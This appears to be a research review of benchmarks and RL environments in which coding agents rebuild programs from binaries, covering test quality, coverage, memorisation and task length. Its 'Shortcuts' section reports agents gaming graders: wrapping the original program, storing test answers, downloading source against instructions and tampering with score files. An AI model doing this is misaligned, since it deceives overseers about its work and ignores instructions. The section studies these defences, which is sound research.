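From the second round, the pipeline helps the agent reach lines that haven't run by tracing backwards through the code to find a command that leads to them. In COLMAP, which builds 3D models from photographs, an agent had skipped one function because it assumed that only a full reconstruction would use it. The trace revealed a much lighter command, and testing it raised the module's coverage from 36 to 45 percent. An agent stops when its tests run 80 percent of its module's code, when it reaches a limit of 5 to 20 rounds, or when it stops making progress.

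A test enters the final set only if it passes four checks:

- The original program passes it. A test that the original fails has recorded the wrong answer.
- The original gets the same result on two separate runs. This removes many tests whose results depend on chance.
- A dummy program that produces no meaningful output fails it. If the dummy passes, the test isn't checking what the program is for.
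- An automatic review of the test's code finds no serious fault. The review applies 37 rules, and it rejects tests that check only for a successful exit code or look for a generic word such as "success".

The agents can repair rejected tests in the next round, and the pipeline drops any that still fail at the end. This leaves 665,512 tests, or about 404 per program. Agents wrote 98.5 percent of them from scratch and adapted the rest from the projects' own tests.

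Yang and colleagues measure the tests' *code coverage*, the share of a program's executable lines that run at least once during testing (for Go, the share of statements). The mean is 72.99 percent and the median 81.63 percent. The median is close to 80 partly because agents stop there. Yang and colleagues attribute some programs' low coverage to code that can't be reached through normal use, and argue that such code doesn't affect the tests' validity. That is fair, but agents that stop at 80 percent probably leave some reachable code untested too.

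These figures compare well with the coverage of programmers' own tests. Yang, Lieret and colleagues generated tests for ProgramBench in a similar way and reached a mean coverage of 79.7 percent, against 56.8 percent for the projects' own tests. Many of those projects tested only individual pieces of code. Twelve had a dedicated set of tests for the whole program, and the generated tests matched or beat the developers' coverage in six of them. For Typst, a typesetting program, the generated tests covered 66 percent and the developers' tests covered 85 percent.

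Coverage shows only that a line ran, and a test may run a line without checking its effect. Scores can depend heavily on what the tests check. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues added quality checks to their test writing, the share of tests that a dummy program could pass fell from 18.5 to 3.7 percent. Four leading models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the new tests, although their ranking stayed the same. A pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strict the tests are.

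A dummy program is also very easy to reject. A more demanding check, called *mutation testing*, would plant small errors in the original one at a time and count how many the tests catch. None of ProgramGym's four checks does this, so they don't show how often a nearly correct copy gets full marks.

The opposite worry is that test writers who can see the source code will test behaviour that the solving agent has no reasonable way to discover. Yang, Lieret and colleagues checked all 200 ProgramBench tasks for this and found no test that used an option missing from the program's documentation or help text. An agent could still fail to try an unusual combination of options, but they consider finding such cases part of the task.

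### A sorting tool with one rare bug

Suppose an agent copies a tool that sorts lines of text. When two lines tie, the original keeps them in their input order. The copy's only error is that it swaps tied lines when the user asks for reverse order.

If the copy mishandles ties when sorting in reverse order, and 6 of 400 tests cover that case, it passes 394, or 98.5 percent, and counts as almost resolved. Someone who ranks customers from highest to lowest spending every morning might see the bug daily, while someone who sorts names alphabetically would never see it. The score depends on the mix of tests, so it doesn't measure how often either person would see the bug.

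The tests could also miss the bug entirely. Suppose each of 404 independent tests has a 0.5 percent chance of including ties in reverse order. The chance that all of them miss is

0.995⁴⁰⁴ ≈ 0.13.

The faulty copy would therefore pass every test and count as resolved about 13 percent of the time. Reducing that to 1 percent would take about 920 tests. If each test had only a 0.1 percent chance of reaching a particular case, all 404 tests would miss it 67 percent of the time. Large programs have many rare cases, and if a program had 50 this rare, the tests would miss about 33 of them on average.

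Coverage feedback improves the odds if the original has separate code for the rare case, because the report shows that code as unreached. It may not help with the sorting tool. Many standard sorting routines keep tied lines in their original order without special code for ties, so ordinary inputs could run every line of code. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, since one agent writes many tests for the same module and, if it overlooks ties in one test, may well overlook them in the next.

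### Where an exact match is the wrong standard

Differential testing works best when the original program has one right output for each input, which programs that use the clock or random numbers often lack. ProgramGym runs every test twice and rejects test scripts that read the clock or use random numbers without a fixed seed. These checks can still miss a program that prints the current year, because two runs on the same day would agree and the clock rule applies only to the test script. A test of that program could be accepted and then fail correct copies once the year changes.

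Other outputs are stable but depend partly on incidental details of how the program was written. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so changing the order of operations can change the last digits. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A copy might also list records in a different order even though the order has no meaning, or place a point on a text chart one character to the left. ProgramGym's automatic review flags tests that seem to depend on such details, but only as a warning, so those tests can stay in the collection.

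Yang, Lieret and colleagues defend counting these details. They argue that the original program is a complete specification, because the agent can run it and see the exact output, and that separating meaningful behaviour from accidental behaviour is subjective. For example, the eighth decimal place may be irrelevant to one user but vital to another who is calculating a satellite's path. They contrast this approach with that of MirrorCode, a similar benchmark whose developers chose programs by hand to avoid the problem. The difference may be small for ProgramBench. Yang and colleagues found only 5 of 200 programs where the problem could plausibly arise, including a calculator and a molecular simulator, and found no tests in those five that depended on it.

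This argument shows that the tasks are possible, but it is a weaker case for using them in training, because an agent that spends an hour reproducing an accidental rounding pattern probably learns little that it can use elsewhere.

Graphics make it harder to choose a standard. A test that requires identical pixels would fail a copy over a slightly different font, while a looser comparison might accept a misplaced button. ProgramGym mostly avoids the issue by excluding programs that need a graphical display, although about 12 percent of its test-writing agents had to write tests for interactive screens in a text terminal.

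Finally, the original may have bugs. If it crashes on an empty file, a test that requires the crash can pass all four of ProgramGym's checks, and a copy that handles the file sensibly will fail that test. Matching the original's bugs is the right standard when replacing an old system, because other software may depend on its quirks. It is a more doubtful standard for training, because a good programmer who noticed the crash would normally report it or ask whether to keep it, and the grader rewards neither.

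### What the grade leaves out

A copy can pass every test and still be a poor program. ProgramBench doesn't measure speed, memory or disk use, and Yang, Lieret and colleagues acknowledge that a copy could be orders of magnitude slower than the original without losing points. The tests also don't measure how readable or maintainable the code is, and the researchers found that models tend to put most of it in a few long files.

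Tests based on ordinary use can also miss security flaws because they rarely include an attack. A copy written in C might pass them all and still overwrite other data in memory when somebody enters a very long name.

Speed would be easier to add to the grade than readability. A grader could time both programs on the same inputs and use the original's speed as a baseline. The original is much less useful for judging readability, because a copy with a different structure may be just as easy to maintain. Somebody would have to decide what good code looks like, and grading would lose much of the objectivity that made replication attractive.

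### Comparing programs symbolically

A stronger check, which analyses both compiled programs, reveals some hidden differences, including security flaws. *Revisiting Re-executability* (Hu, Wang and Leach, 2026) applies it to decompilation, which turns a compiled program back into source code. The method, *symbolic execution*, treats the input as an unknown, like x in algebra, and follows different routes through each program, recording the conditions that lead to each route. A solver then takes one route through the original and one through the copy, and looks for an input that would send the programs down those routes and produce different outputs. If it finds one, the system runs both programs on that input to confirm the difference.

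The main example is a function that decides whether a request fits inside a block of memory. The original rejects any request that extends past the end of the block. The copy adds the request's starting position to its length and accepts the request if the sum is no larger than the block's size. It passes all the supplied tests, including those at the boundary. But a 32-bit sum returns to zero after 4,294,967,295, so a request that starts at that position with a length of 1 has a sum of 0, and the copy accepts it. An ordinary user would hardly ever make that request, but an attacker might.

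Hu and colleagues took 120 functions, compiled each in eight ways, and ran ten tests on every candidate copy. Symbolic comparison found confirmed differences in 4.5 percent of the copies that passed all ten. *Fuzzing*, which tries large numbers of automatically varied inputs, found them in 2.4 percent.

Their results also give some idea of how far to trust coverage. In one of the two collections of functions, the ten tests covered 93 percent of the lines on average, and symbolic comparison found differences in 2.4 percent of the copies that passed. In the other, the tests covered 70 percent, and symbolic comparison found differences in 6.4 percent. The collection with higher coverage had fewer hidden errors, but it still had some. Two collections are too few to establish a pattern, and ProgramGym runs hundreds of tests on whole programs instead of ten on a single function. Still, its mean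 coverage of 73 percent doesn't show that a copy with a perfect score is free of errors.

Symbolic comparison isn't ready to replace tests for whole programs. The number of routes through a program grows quickly with each branch and loop, and functions that use files or run several operations at once need extra modelling. Even for single functions, only 56.5 percent of the tasks produced a copy that passed the tests and completed the comparison with no difference found. Most of the others ran out of time or finished only part of the comparison. A trainer could instead use symbolic comparison to check only important functions and turn each difference found into a new hidden test.

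### What the trainer still has to supply

Once the original is running, getting the correct answer for one more input takes almost no work. Random inputs are also easy to generate, but most random text isn't a valid template or configuration file, so it would mainly test the program's error messages. Finding useful inputs takes more work. ProgramGym used about 205,000 tokens per surviving test, or 20 cents at the price assumed earlier.

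Records of real use would be a better guide than code coverage to which inputs matter. *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) describes PANKTI, a tool that monitors a program in everyday operation and generates tests from the data it collects. Trainers who collect programs from GitHub don't normally have such records, so they rely on coverage. Coverage gives weight to features with a lot of code, even if few people use them, and can give too little to a popular feature that takes only a few lines.

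The grader therefore only partly exists already. The original program supplies the expected answers wherever its output is stable, but a faulty copy can get full marks, or a good one can fail, if the developers carelessly choose the test inputs or how closely the copy must match.

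## Shortcuts and memorised source code

Tests examine only what a finished copy does, so they can't show how the agent produced it. An agent asked to rebuild gron could get full marks without working out how the program behaves:

- It could submit a few lines of code that pass every input to the real gron and print the result.
- If it knew the tests, it could store their inputs in a table next to the right outputs.
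- It could download gron's source code, or find a leftover copy on the computer, and compile that.
- It could write the source code from memory, if the model read it during pretraining.

### Why loopholes matter more in training

Anyone who notices a shortcut in a benchmark can discard the inflated score, but in RL the score also changes the model. Suppose a model attempts a task 64 times. In one attempt it calls the original program and passes every test, while in the other 63 it works honestly and passes 40 percent on average. Many algorithms compare each attempt with the group's average, here 41 percent. The shortcut beats that average by 59 points, while an unusually good honest attempt that passes 60 percent beats it by 19, so the algorithm pushes the model about three times as strongly towards the shortcut as towards that honest attempt.

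The problem is worse if the reward depends on passing every test. When no honest attempt passes them all, training reinforces only the shortcut. This is most likely with long programs, which agents seldom rebuild perfectly.

One loophole can also spoil many tasks. If a pipeline leaves source code in the same folder in hundreds of environments, a model that learns to look there will have an advantage in all of them.

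The problem is milder in SFT. Trainers who keep the trajectories with the highest pass rates will also keep successful shortcuts, and the student model will learn to imitate them. But trainers can search a fixed set of trajectories for shortcuts before training on it, whereas RL keeps producing new trajectories.

### How often agents try

In ProgramDistill, agents restore missing features to web applications. Kim and colleagues checked nine models on 300 tasks for shortcut attempts, which they defined as trying to read the project's version history, download the application's public source code, open protected grading files, or access the complete application outside the permitted browser. The agents made at least one such attempt in 7.2 percent of trajectories. The rate was 19.0 percent for xAI's Grok 4.6 and 17.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and these two models account for more than half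 of the trajectories with an attempt. For GPT-6 Astra the rate was 0.3 percent, or one trajectory in 300.

Kim and colleagues had designed the environment to block these routes, so the figures measure how often agents tried them, not how often the routes worked. The figures include only the attempts that the researchers identified.

A shortcut rate of 0.3 percent is high enough to matter in training, though it may be negligible in a benchmark. If an agent independently has a 1 in 300 chance of trying a shortcut on each attempt, the chance that it tries at least one in 64 attempts at a task is about 19 percent. Over five training runs, or 320 attempts, the chance is 66 percent. Training can start to reinforce a shortcut after it works once.

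Agents try to take shortcuts more often when the source code is easy to get. In early trials of ProgramBench, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 used a program's help text to identify its GitHub project, then downloaded the code. Yang, Lieret and colleagues later gave four models unrestricted internet access but told them not to look up the source code. A panel of nine language-model judges flagged violations in 36 percent of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 20 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 1 percent for GPT-5 mini. For the three models with high rates, looking up source code accounted for 79 to 95 percent of the flagged cases.

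An instruction is therefore a weak defence even in a benchmark. In RL it could be counterproductive, because a model that scores higher by ignoring the instruction learns to ignore it.

### Keeping the original away from the grader

Epoch AI developed MirrorCode, a benchmark of 25 programs, with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its grader moves the agent's code to a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the original program, so a copy that calls the original fails.

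ProgramBench instead deletes any file whose hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, matches the original's. Changing one byte of a file changes its hash, so an agent could evade this check with a slightly altered copy of the original. But the agent would have to read the original to copy it, and ProgramBench only lets it run the file. This restriction also prevents the agent from decompiling the original. A user with administrator rights can generally bypass such file permissions, so the agent must not have those rights. MirrorCode's approach looks more robust because it doesn't depend on recognising the original.

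Neither method stops a copy from calling a different program that does the same job. An agent asked to rebuild a sorting tool could write a program that calls the sort command included with most Linux systems. ProgramBench's rules forbid handing the work to an external tool, but a grader that only compares outputs wouldn't detect this. To enforce the rule, a trainer would have to remove such tools from the grading sandbox or inspect the code.

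### Hiding the tests

MirrorCode's agents can see some of the tests and run their code against them while they work. To stop agents from storing the answers, Epoch AI hides an average of 34 percent of the tests and counts a task as solved only if the copy passes all of them. A table of stored answers would pass only the visible tests.

This works for a benchmark that requires a perfect score, but using the same mix of tests in RL and rewarding the overall pass rate would be dangerous. The table would score 66 percent, which may well be more than an honest attempt at a difficult program would score. A trainer should calculate the reward from hidden tests alone. ProgramBench avoids the problem by hiding every test.

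An agent might also interfere with the grader, for instance by changing the file that records its score. MirrorCode's grader runs outside the sandbox where the agent works and compares the copy's recorded output with the original's. ProgramDistill's grader takes only the submitted source code and rebuilds a clean version of the application with it, so the agent's other changes don't carry over. Kim and colleagues caution that they didn't design their isolation to contain arbitrary hostile code.

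Epoch AI also ran a red-team test in which it told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded with the current setup. This is better evidence that the setup prevents cheating than the absence of cheating in ordinary runs, because these agents were trying to cheat. It doesn't show that the setup would withstand RL, in which a model can attempt every task hundreds of times and training reinforces whatever works.

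### Removing the source code

Yang, Lieret and colleagues first prepared ProgramBench's environments by compiling each program and having an agent write a script to delete the source. The scripts often missed hidden folders and files left over from the build, and the agents rebuilding the programs found them. They now create a new environment and copy in only the compiled program, its documentation and some test files that an agent couldn't easily make itself. They also erase the project's version history, which could reveal its name and web address.

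Chen and colleagues' scan of MindForge's compiled programs catches those that contain readable source code. But it can't remove the machine instructions, and if the agent could read the file, a decompiler could turn those instructions into approximate source code.

Blocking the internet prevents the most common shortcut, but it also prevents legitimate work, such as reading a library's manual. Yang, Lieret and colleagues therefore first tried leaving the internet on and using the nine judges to catch violations. The judges disagreed on 40 to 57 percent of tasks for the three models that cheated often. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of libraries that the original program probably used, but not of the program itself. Five judges called this cheating and four didn't. In another, the same model read the public documentation for the program's own code library, which four judges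 called cheating and five didn't.

The researchers concluded that they should block the internet by default. ProgramBench's instructions still ban looking up source code and warn that an automated judge will disqualify violators, partly so that agents don't waste time on methods that no longer work.

A judge this unreliable would be a poor basis for penalties in RL. It would sometimes punish a model for reasonable research and reward any cheating it failed to recognise. The judges disagreed most about Claude Opus 4.6, whose methods Yang, Lieret and colleagues describe as more subtle. Training against such a judge could therefore make cheating harder to detect without making it less common.

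### What the model already remembers

None of these defences affects what a model learned in pretraining. The programs in these collections are mostly public and well known, so their source code is probably in many models' training data. The median ProgramBench project is 7.9 years old and has 2,124 stars on GitHub.

An agent rebuilding gron should benefit from knowing the JSON standard, just as a programmer would. Remembering gron's own code is a problem because it replaces the exploration and design that the task is meant to exercise. It is also hard to detect, since an agent runs the same commands whether it writes a function from memory or works it out.

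Leading models have nearly reached the maximum score on Commit0-Lite, a benchmark in which agents rebuild 16 public Python libraries. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, think this is likely because the models trained on those libraries and recall their code. They don't test this explanation, and the benchmark also gives agents the layout of the code and its unit tests, which make the work easier.

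Epoch AI has more direct evidence from screening MirrorCode's programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models succeeded on several programs where it found no such signs, and failed on programs where it did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation probably didn't dominate the results, but says it can't rule out a contribution.

If the screen for memorised code works, the successes are stronger evidence than the failures, because they suggest that agents can rebuild programs they haven't memorised. The failures on memorised programs show only that memorisation isn't enough, and those programs may have been harder. The screen could also miss knowledge that surfaces only once an agent runs the program and sees familiar output. A better test would compare programs of similar size and difficulty, some of them published after the model's training data ended.

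Yang, Lieret and colleagues also tried making models use a different programming language from the original, which in theory should stop them from writing out remembered code. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, rose by 4.2 percent for each of three GPT models, and barely changed for the rest. It is hard to draw a conclusion about recall from these results, because a model can translate code it remembers, and a lower score may only mean that it is worse at the new language. Many models also switched to Python, which may have suited them better than their original choice.

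The copies are some evidence against word-for-word recall. Among those that passed at least 75 percent of ProgramBench's tests, the median copy had 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. Most of these models evidently weren't reproducing whole projects. They could still have remembered details, such as an unusual default setting or the wording of an error message, and used them in their own code.

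### What recall does to training

If remembered details raise the score, RL will make the model more likely to rely on memory. This could improve its results on popular programs without teaching it much about investigating unfamiliar ones. The reward is still partly useful, because the agent has to get its code working, and the version it remembers may differ from the one it is supposed to copy. When they differ, an agent that checks its memory against the running program will do better than one that doesn't.

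Memorisation can also mislead trainers about how hard a task is. They want tasks that a model sometimes solves, and a program that would otherwise be far too hard may seem suitable because the model has memorised parts of its code.

Memorised code can also affect SFT, because the teacher model may have seen the programs' source in pretraining. MindForge's programs come from public lists on GitHub. Chen and colleagues argue that MindForge avoids contamination because the agent never has access to the source, but this covers only access within the sandbox. If the teacher writes a detail from memory, nothing in the trajectory supports it, so a student without the same memory is trained to guess.

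A trainer could estimate how much a model relies on memorised source code by asking it to write each program from only its name and a one-line description. If this copy passes 50 percent of the hidden tests, and a copy written with access to the original and its documentation passes 60 percent, most of the second score probably reflects prior knowledge. The trainer could then drop the task or reward the model only for passing tests that the first copy failed. General knowledge, such as familiarity with JSON, would also help the first copy pass tests, so this method would overestimate recall of the source and penalise general knowledge too.

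Yang and colleagues drew ProgramGym's programs from public GitHub projects, and MindForge's came from lists of recommended tools, so models may have seen many of them, perhaps repeatedly in copies and tutorials. Using more obscure programs would reduce the risk of memorisation, but probably fewer of them would make good tasks.

Trainers could instead change a popular program before compiling it, for example by renaming options or altering how it orders results. Code written from memory would then fail some tests, and the agent would have to discover the changes by running the program. Each change would require new documentation and tests, and arbitrary changes might make the program less coherent than one designed for real use.

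MirrorCode keeps 3 of its 25 targets private, which makes it harder for developers to train on those tasks. Models may still have seen the code for these programs if it is open source. A company's internal software is less likely to have been in the training data, but trainers would need the company's permission to use it.

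## How long the tasks are and how far agents get

Barnett and colleagues expected a replication task to keep an agent working for the equivalent of a month of human development. Many short tasks with reliable graders, such as maths problems, already exist, so the method's appeal depends largely on its tasks being long. But length can mean the hours a skilled person would need, the steps or tokens an agent uses, or the number of behaviours that depend on one another, and a task can be long by one measure and short by another.

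### Three measures of length

The 200 programs in ProgramBench look long by human standards. The median program has 8,635 lines of code, and the median project has 22 contributors and 646 commits (saved sets of changes). Yang, Lieret and colleagues don't estimate how long a person would take to rebuild any of them. A project's history is a poor substitute because it includes abandoned designs and years of small repairs that someone copying the finished program could skip.

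The 2025 proposal treats a 10,000-line tool as about a month's work. At that rate, the median program would take a little under a month, the database SQLite (75,000 lines) more than seven months, and FFmpeg (486,000 lines) about four years. These are guesses, and effort probably doesn't grow in proportion to line count.

The number of steps depends heavily on the agent. On the same programs, GPT-5.4 issued a median of 17 commands and Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued 868. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all its code in one step. Agents had up to 1,000 steps and six hours, but they submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1 percent of runs.

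With newer models, the difference between human time and agent time is very large. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 16 programs that ProgramBench rates as hard. Working alone, the agent stopped after an average of 67 minutes on programs that would probably take a person months to rebuild. Its rebuilt versions passed 73.5 percent of the hidden tests, so it left the work unfinished.

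### ProgramBench since its launch

Yang, Lieret and colleagues released ProgramBench in May 2026 and tested nine models against its 248,853 hidden tests. No model resolved any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with six programs (3 percent) "almost resolved". Six of the nine models had none in that category. Scores were higher on small tools such as gron, but no model came close to resolving FFmpeg or the PHP interpreter.

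Even in copies that passed at least 75 percent of the tests, models used far fewer files and fewer functions than the original programmers did. In these copies, the four models that the researchers examined most closely wrote 10 to 29 percent as many functions as the originals contain, and their functions were longer.

Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had solved a program within a week of the launch. In its introduction to an interview with John Yang, the data company Snorkel AI identifies the program as cmatrix, which fills a terminal with falling characters. The model solved it at two reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python.

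By September, the evaluation company Vals AI listed Claude Fable 5.1 third among 66 models, with a score of 7 percent, on its results page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The stated margin of error is consistent with 14 out of 200 programs. It isn't clear whether Vals AI counts only perfect copies or also those that pass 95 percent of the tests. The best launch result was zero programs on the stricter count and six on the looser one, so 14 would be an increase on either.

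Scores for Anthropic's models need some caution for another reason. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Its fallback rate on ProgramBench was 100 percent. If Fable 5.1 does the same, its score may understate what it can do.

Average pass rates are much higher than these counts. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 79.5 percent of the tests on a random sample of 30 programs. The gap is partly because a copy must pass every test to count as resolved, and the median program has 770 tests. If a copy had an independent 99 percent chance of passing each test, it would pass all 770 only 0.04 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it would pass them all 46 percent of the time. In practice, one mistake often causes several failures, which makes a perfect score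 somewhat more likely than this. Still, the number of resolved programs mainly measures how often an agent avoids even rare mistakes, so it can stay close to zero while the copies improve a great deal.

### Whether the large programs are possible

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is, because the agent receives only "a bit of documentation" and a program to run, and must then pass tests it never sees. This objection is strongest for large programs. In SpecFirst, Chen and colleagues give the example of gomplate, the template tool. Its introductory file describes its purpose and common options, but no short document could explain how each of its many functions for mathematics, text, networking and more handles every kind of input.

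Yang, Lieret and colleagues reply that the agent can discover the missing behaviour by running the program, much as a developer might ask a product manager what a particular option should do.

This shows that every answer is available, but not that an agent can work out which of nearly unlimited questions to ask. The agent can't see which lines of the source code it hasn't reached, unlike the agents that wrote the tests. Chen and colleagues found that when GPT-5.5 explored the original programs, its commands ran 55.1 percent of their lines on average, while ProgramBench's tests run 79.7 percent. Many tests must therefore check code that the agent never ran.

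But the agents stopped long before they ran out of time, so low scores are weak evidence that the tasks are impossible. The solution to cmatrix shows that small programs can be rebuilt. We don't yet know whether an agent could find every tested behaviour of a program like FFmpeg within any realistic budget.

### MirrorCode's larger budgets

MirrorCode gives agents more help and far more time than ProgramBench does. Agents can check their code against some of the tests, so they can see when a copy is incomplete. In ProgramBench they have to judge this for themselves. MirrorCode's 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, compression tools and software for biology. A copy must reproduce the original's normal output and error messages exactly.

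Epoch AI ranks models on the 15 medium and large programs and has them rebuild each one in two languages, generally Go and the much less common Ada. A model attempts each of these 30 tasks three times. Its score is the share of its attempts that produce a perfect copy, averaged across the 15 programs, with no credit for partial success.

Each attempt can use up to seven days and 10 billion tokens, about 56,000 times as many tokens as an average MindForge trajectory. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, an attempt that used them all would cost $10,000, and the 64 attempts that an RL run might make at one task would cost $640,000. These costs are upper limits, but they show that a task can be practical for a benchmark but too long for RL.

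Models have fully rebuilt several of these programs when given enough time and a way to measure their progress. Epoch AI made the ranking harder than its original study by leaving out the small programs, so scores from the two aren't directly comparable.

### When behaviours depend on one another

In ProgramDistill, Kim and colleagues measured the effect of length more directly by varying how many connected behaviours an agent had to restore to a web application. In one task, a copy of Trello was missing eight stages, from logging in and creating a board to moving cards between lists and editing comments. Claude Opus 5 completed the task in 317 steps, repeatedly looking at the working version, changing the code and checking the result.

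Success fell sharply as the number of missing behaviours rose:

| Model | One behaviour missing | Eight behaviours missing | Eight, if each were an independent repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 32% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 32% | 51% |

The last column shows the success rate expected if the repairs don't affect each other. For example, Opus 5 repairs one behaviour 96 percent of the time, so it should get all eight right 0.96⁸, or 72 percent, of the time. All three models did considerably worse than this, which suggests that combining the repairs was harder than doing them separately. The size of the effect is uncertain because the samples are small, with 50 tasks at the first level and 25 at the last, and the behaviours at the end of a long chain may also be harder individually.

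Kim and colleagues offer an explanation based on how the agents spent their time. As the number of missing behaviours rose from one to eight, the amount of code to restore grew about ninefold, but agents looked at the working application only about twice as often in total. Per missing behaviour, the number of looks fell by about 75 percent, from 34.6 to 8.5. Agents also checked their own version about 75 percent less per behaviour, while editing fell by only about 55 percent.

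Some of this decline is reasonable, because one visit to a page can reveal several behaviours. But the agents evidently missed a lot. Kim and colleagues also asked three models to rebuild twelve applications almost from scratch. GPT-6 Astra reproduced 49.2 percent of the tested workflows and Opus 5 reproduced 28.8 percent. The researchers then had GPT-6 Astra classify 977 failures from these runs. It classified 59.2 percent as cases where the agent had never observed the behaviour in the original, only 1.8 percent as cases where the agent had seen the behaviour but not tried to implement it, and the rest as faulty implementations.

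Opus 5 collected about four times as many views of the applications as Astra in these runs but still recovered less, so looking more isn't enough. The agents also often failed to repeat the exact workflow in both versions after the last change. They checked only that their application or a related feature worked. One agent tested that its résumé editor could create and export a résumé, but its code for importing one from another program was broken.

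### Getting agents to keep working

If agents fail because they stop investigating too soon, changing the scaffold (the software that organises a model's work) may help without any training. SpecFirst divides the job between two agents. One only explores the original program and writes down what it finds, under headings such as options, error patterns and edge cases. The other writes the new program from these notes, but can still run the original if something is unclear.

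This method raised GPT-5.5's average pass rate on ProgramBench from 59.0 to 65.1 percent, and on hard programs from 30.8 to 40.0 percent. The share of programs it almost resolved rose from 1.5 to 6.5 percent. The other three models that Chen and colleagues tested also improved. Because the method adds an extra agent, some of the gain may come from the additional work rather than from putting the specification first.

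Chen and colleagues argue that allowing more computation wouldn't help on its own, because their ordinary agents chose to stop after using 2 to 18 percent of the permitted steps. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that more computation does help if the agent is made to use it. They chose three hard programs on which a single agent had passed only about half the tests. Each time the agent stopped, they sent it an automatic message with the time remaining and an instruction to keep comparing its copy with the original. In runs of up to 20 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol passed a median of about 75 percent of the tests and GPT-6.1 Sol about 92 percent.

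Adding one sentence to an agent's instructions can improve its results. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47 percent of the tests for atlas, a tool for managing database designs, but 75 percent when Lyu and colleagues told it to try out every part of the original before writing any code. Across 15 hard programs, the average gain was 6.7 points and the median was 1.3, so a few programs account for most of the improvement. The same sentence didn't help GPT-6.1 Sol, which already worked for much longer on its own.

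Developers can also let a main agent hand parts of the job to *subagents*, separate agents that work at the same time and report back. Lyu and colleagues compared the two arrangements across three generations of OpenAI's Sol models:

| Model | Random programs, alone | Random programs, with subagents | Cost with subagents | Hard programs, alone | Gain from subagents on hard programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
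| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times | 56.4% | 8.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times | 55.5% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times | 73.5% | 2.8 points |

The gains on random programs are small compared with the noise, since two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol with the same arrangement differed by about 7 points on an average program. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's 4.7-point gain came from one program. The benefit on hard programs shrank with each generation.

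Samway and colleagues are more positive about teams, which beat single agents in their tests but cost three to seven times as much. Teams used the extra agents most efficiently when they explored the original software and planned before coding began. Teams that shared only this work did as well as teams that also shared the coding and checking, and cost half as much. Cheap models were useful as explorers, but when they wrote the code, the team did worse than its leader would have done alone.

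Samway and colleagues saw the largest gains from teams on easy programs, whereas Lyu and colleagues saw them on hard ones. One possible reason is that Samway and colleagues' single agents made only about 20 tool calls per program, so they may have left even simple programs half explored. Lyu and colleagues' single agents used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at a higher reasoning setting and worked for 39 minutes on average.

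In both studies, finding out what the program does limits agents more than writing the code. That makes investigation a large part of what a long replication task could teach.

### One long task or many short ones

A program can be large because it has many separate features or because its parts depend closely on one another. Gomplate is closer to the first kind. An agent can write Gomplate's function for adding numbers without knowing how the one for reading network addresses works, so rebuilding the library is largely a long series of small jobs. A compiler is closer to the second kind. If the agent gets the parsing wrong in the first stage, the later stages will produce wrong results even if it writes them well.

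In Lyu and colleagues' longest runs, the effect of using subagents varied by program. On delta, which displays changes between versions of a file, subagents wrote 22 separate code files and ended clearly ahead of a single agent at equal cost. The single GPT-5.6 Sol agent had put all 7,728 lines in one file. On solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity, all three GPT-5.6 Sol runs with subagents ended below the single agent. Three programs are too few to establish a rule, and agents can successfully divide the work of writing a compiler. Lyu and colleagues cite an industrial case in which 16 Claude agents working in parallel wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that can build a bootable version of the core of the Linux operating system.

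A single agent may do better by treating a long job as several shorter ones. Lyu and colleagues compared agents that continued the same conversation after 8 to 12 hours of work with fresh agents that started a new conversation from the same code. The fresh agents progressed faster over the first hour in all six comparisons, but the final scores were close in all but one. In that comparison, the continuing agent spent an hour on syntax highlighting, the only unfinished item in its notes, and six hours later it passed the same tests as before. The fresh agents checked a wider range of features and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

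Many applications are also fairly shallow from the user's side. In the 26 that Kim and colleagues explored, each behaviour came at the end of a chain averaging 3.4 steps, including the behaviour itself, and the longest chain had 17. These figures count only dependencies that a user can see, and the code may have many more.

The two kinds of length probably differ in training value. A long list of separate features gives practice in keeping track of what remains and maintaining quality, which were among the skills the 2025 proposal called for. It gives less practice in making an early design decision and dealing with its consequences later. The number of lines doesn't show which kind of length a task has. A trainer could better estimate how much the features depend on each other by disabling one module of the original at a time and counting how many tests for other features fail.

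### When agents pass everything

Tasks are no use for RL once every attempt succeeds, and models are already reaching that point on the easiest ones. GPT-6 Astra solved all 50 of the single-behaviour tasks that Kim and colleagues gave it. If it did as well on the rest of the single-behaviour tasks, 2,862 of their 4,063 tasks (70 percent) would be useless for training it further. The tasks with several missing behaviours would still be useful, and trainers can make more of them from the same applications.

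Whole programs should stay useful for training longer. A trainer who rewards the share of tests passed can train agents on most of ProgramBench's programs today, because agents' copies still vary in quality. But as pass rates approach 100 percent, more of the remaining failures will involve rare cases, some of them accidents of how the original was written. An agent could then keep raising its score without becoming a better programmer.

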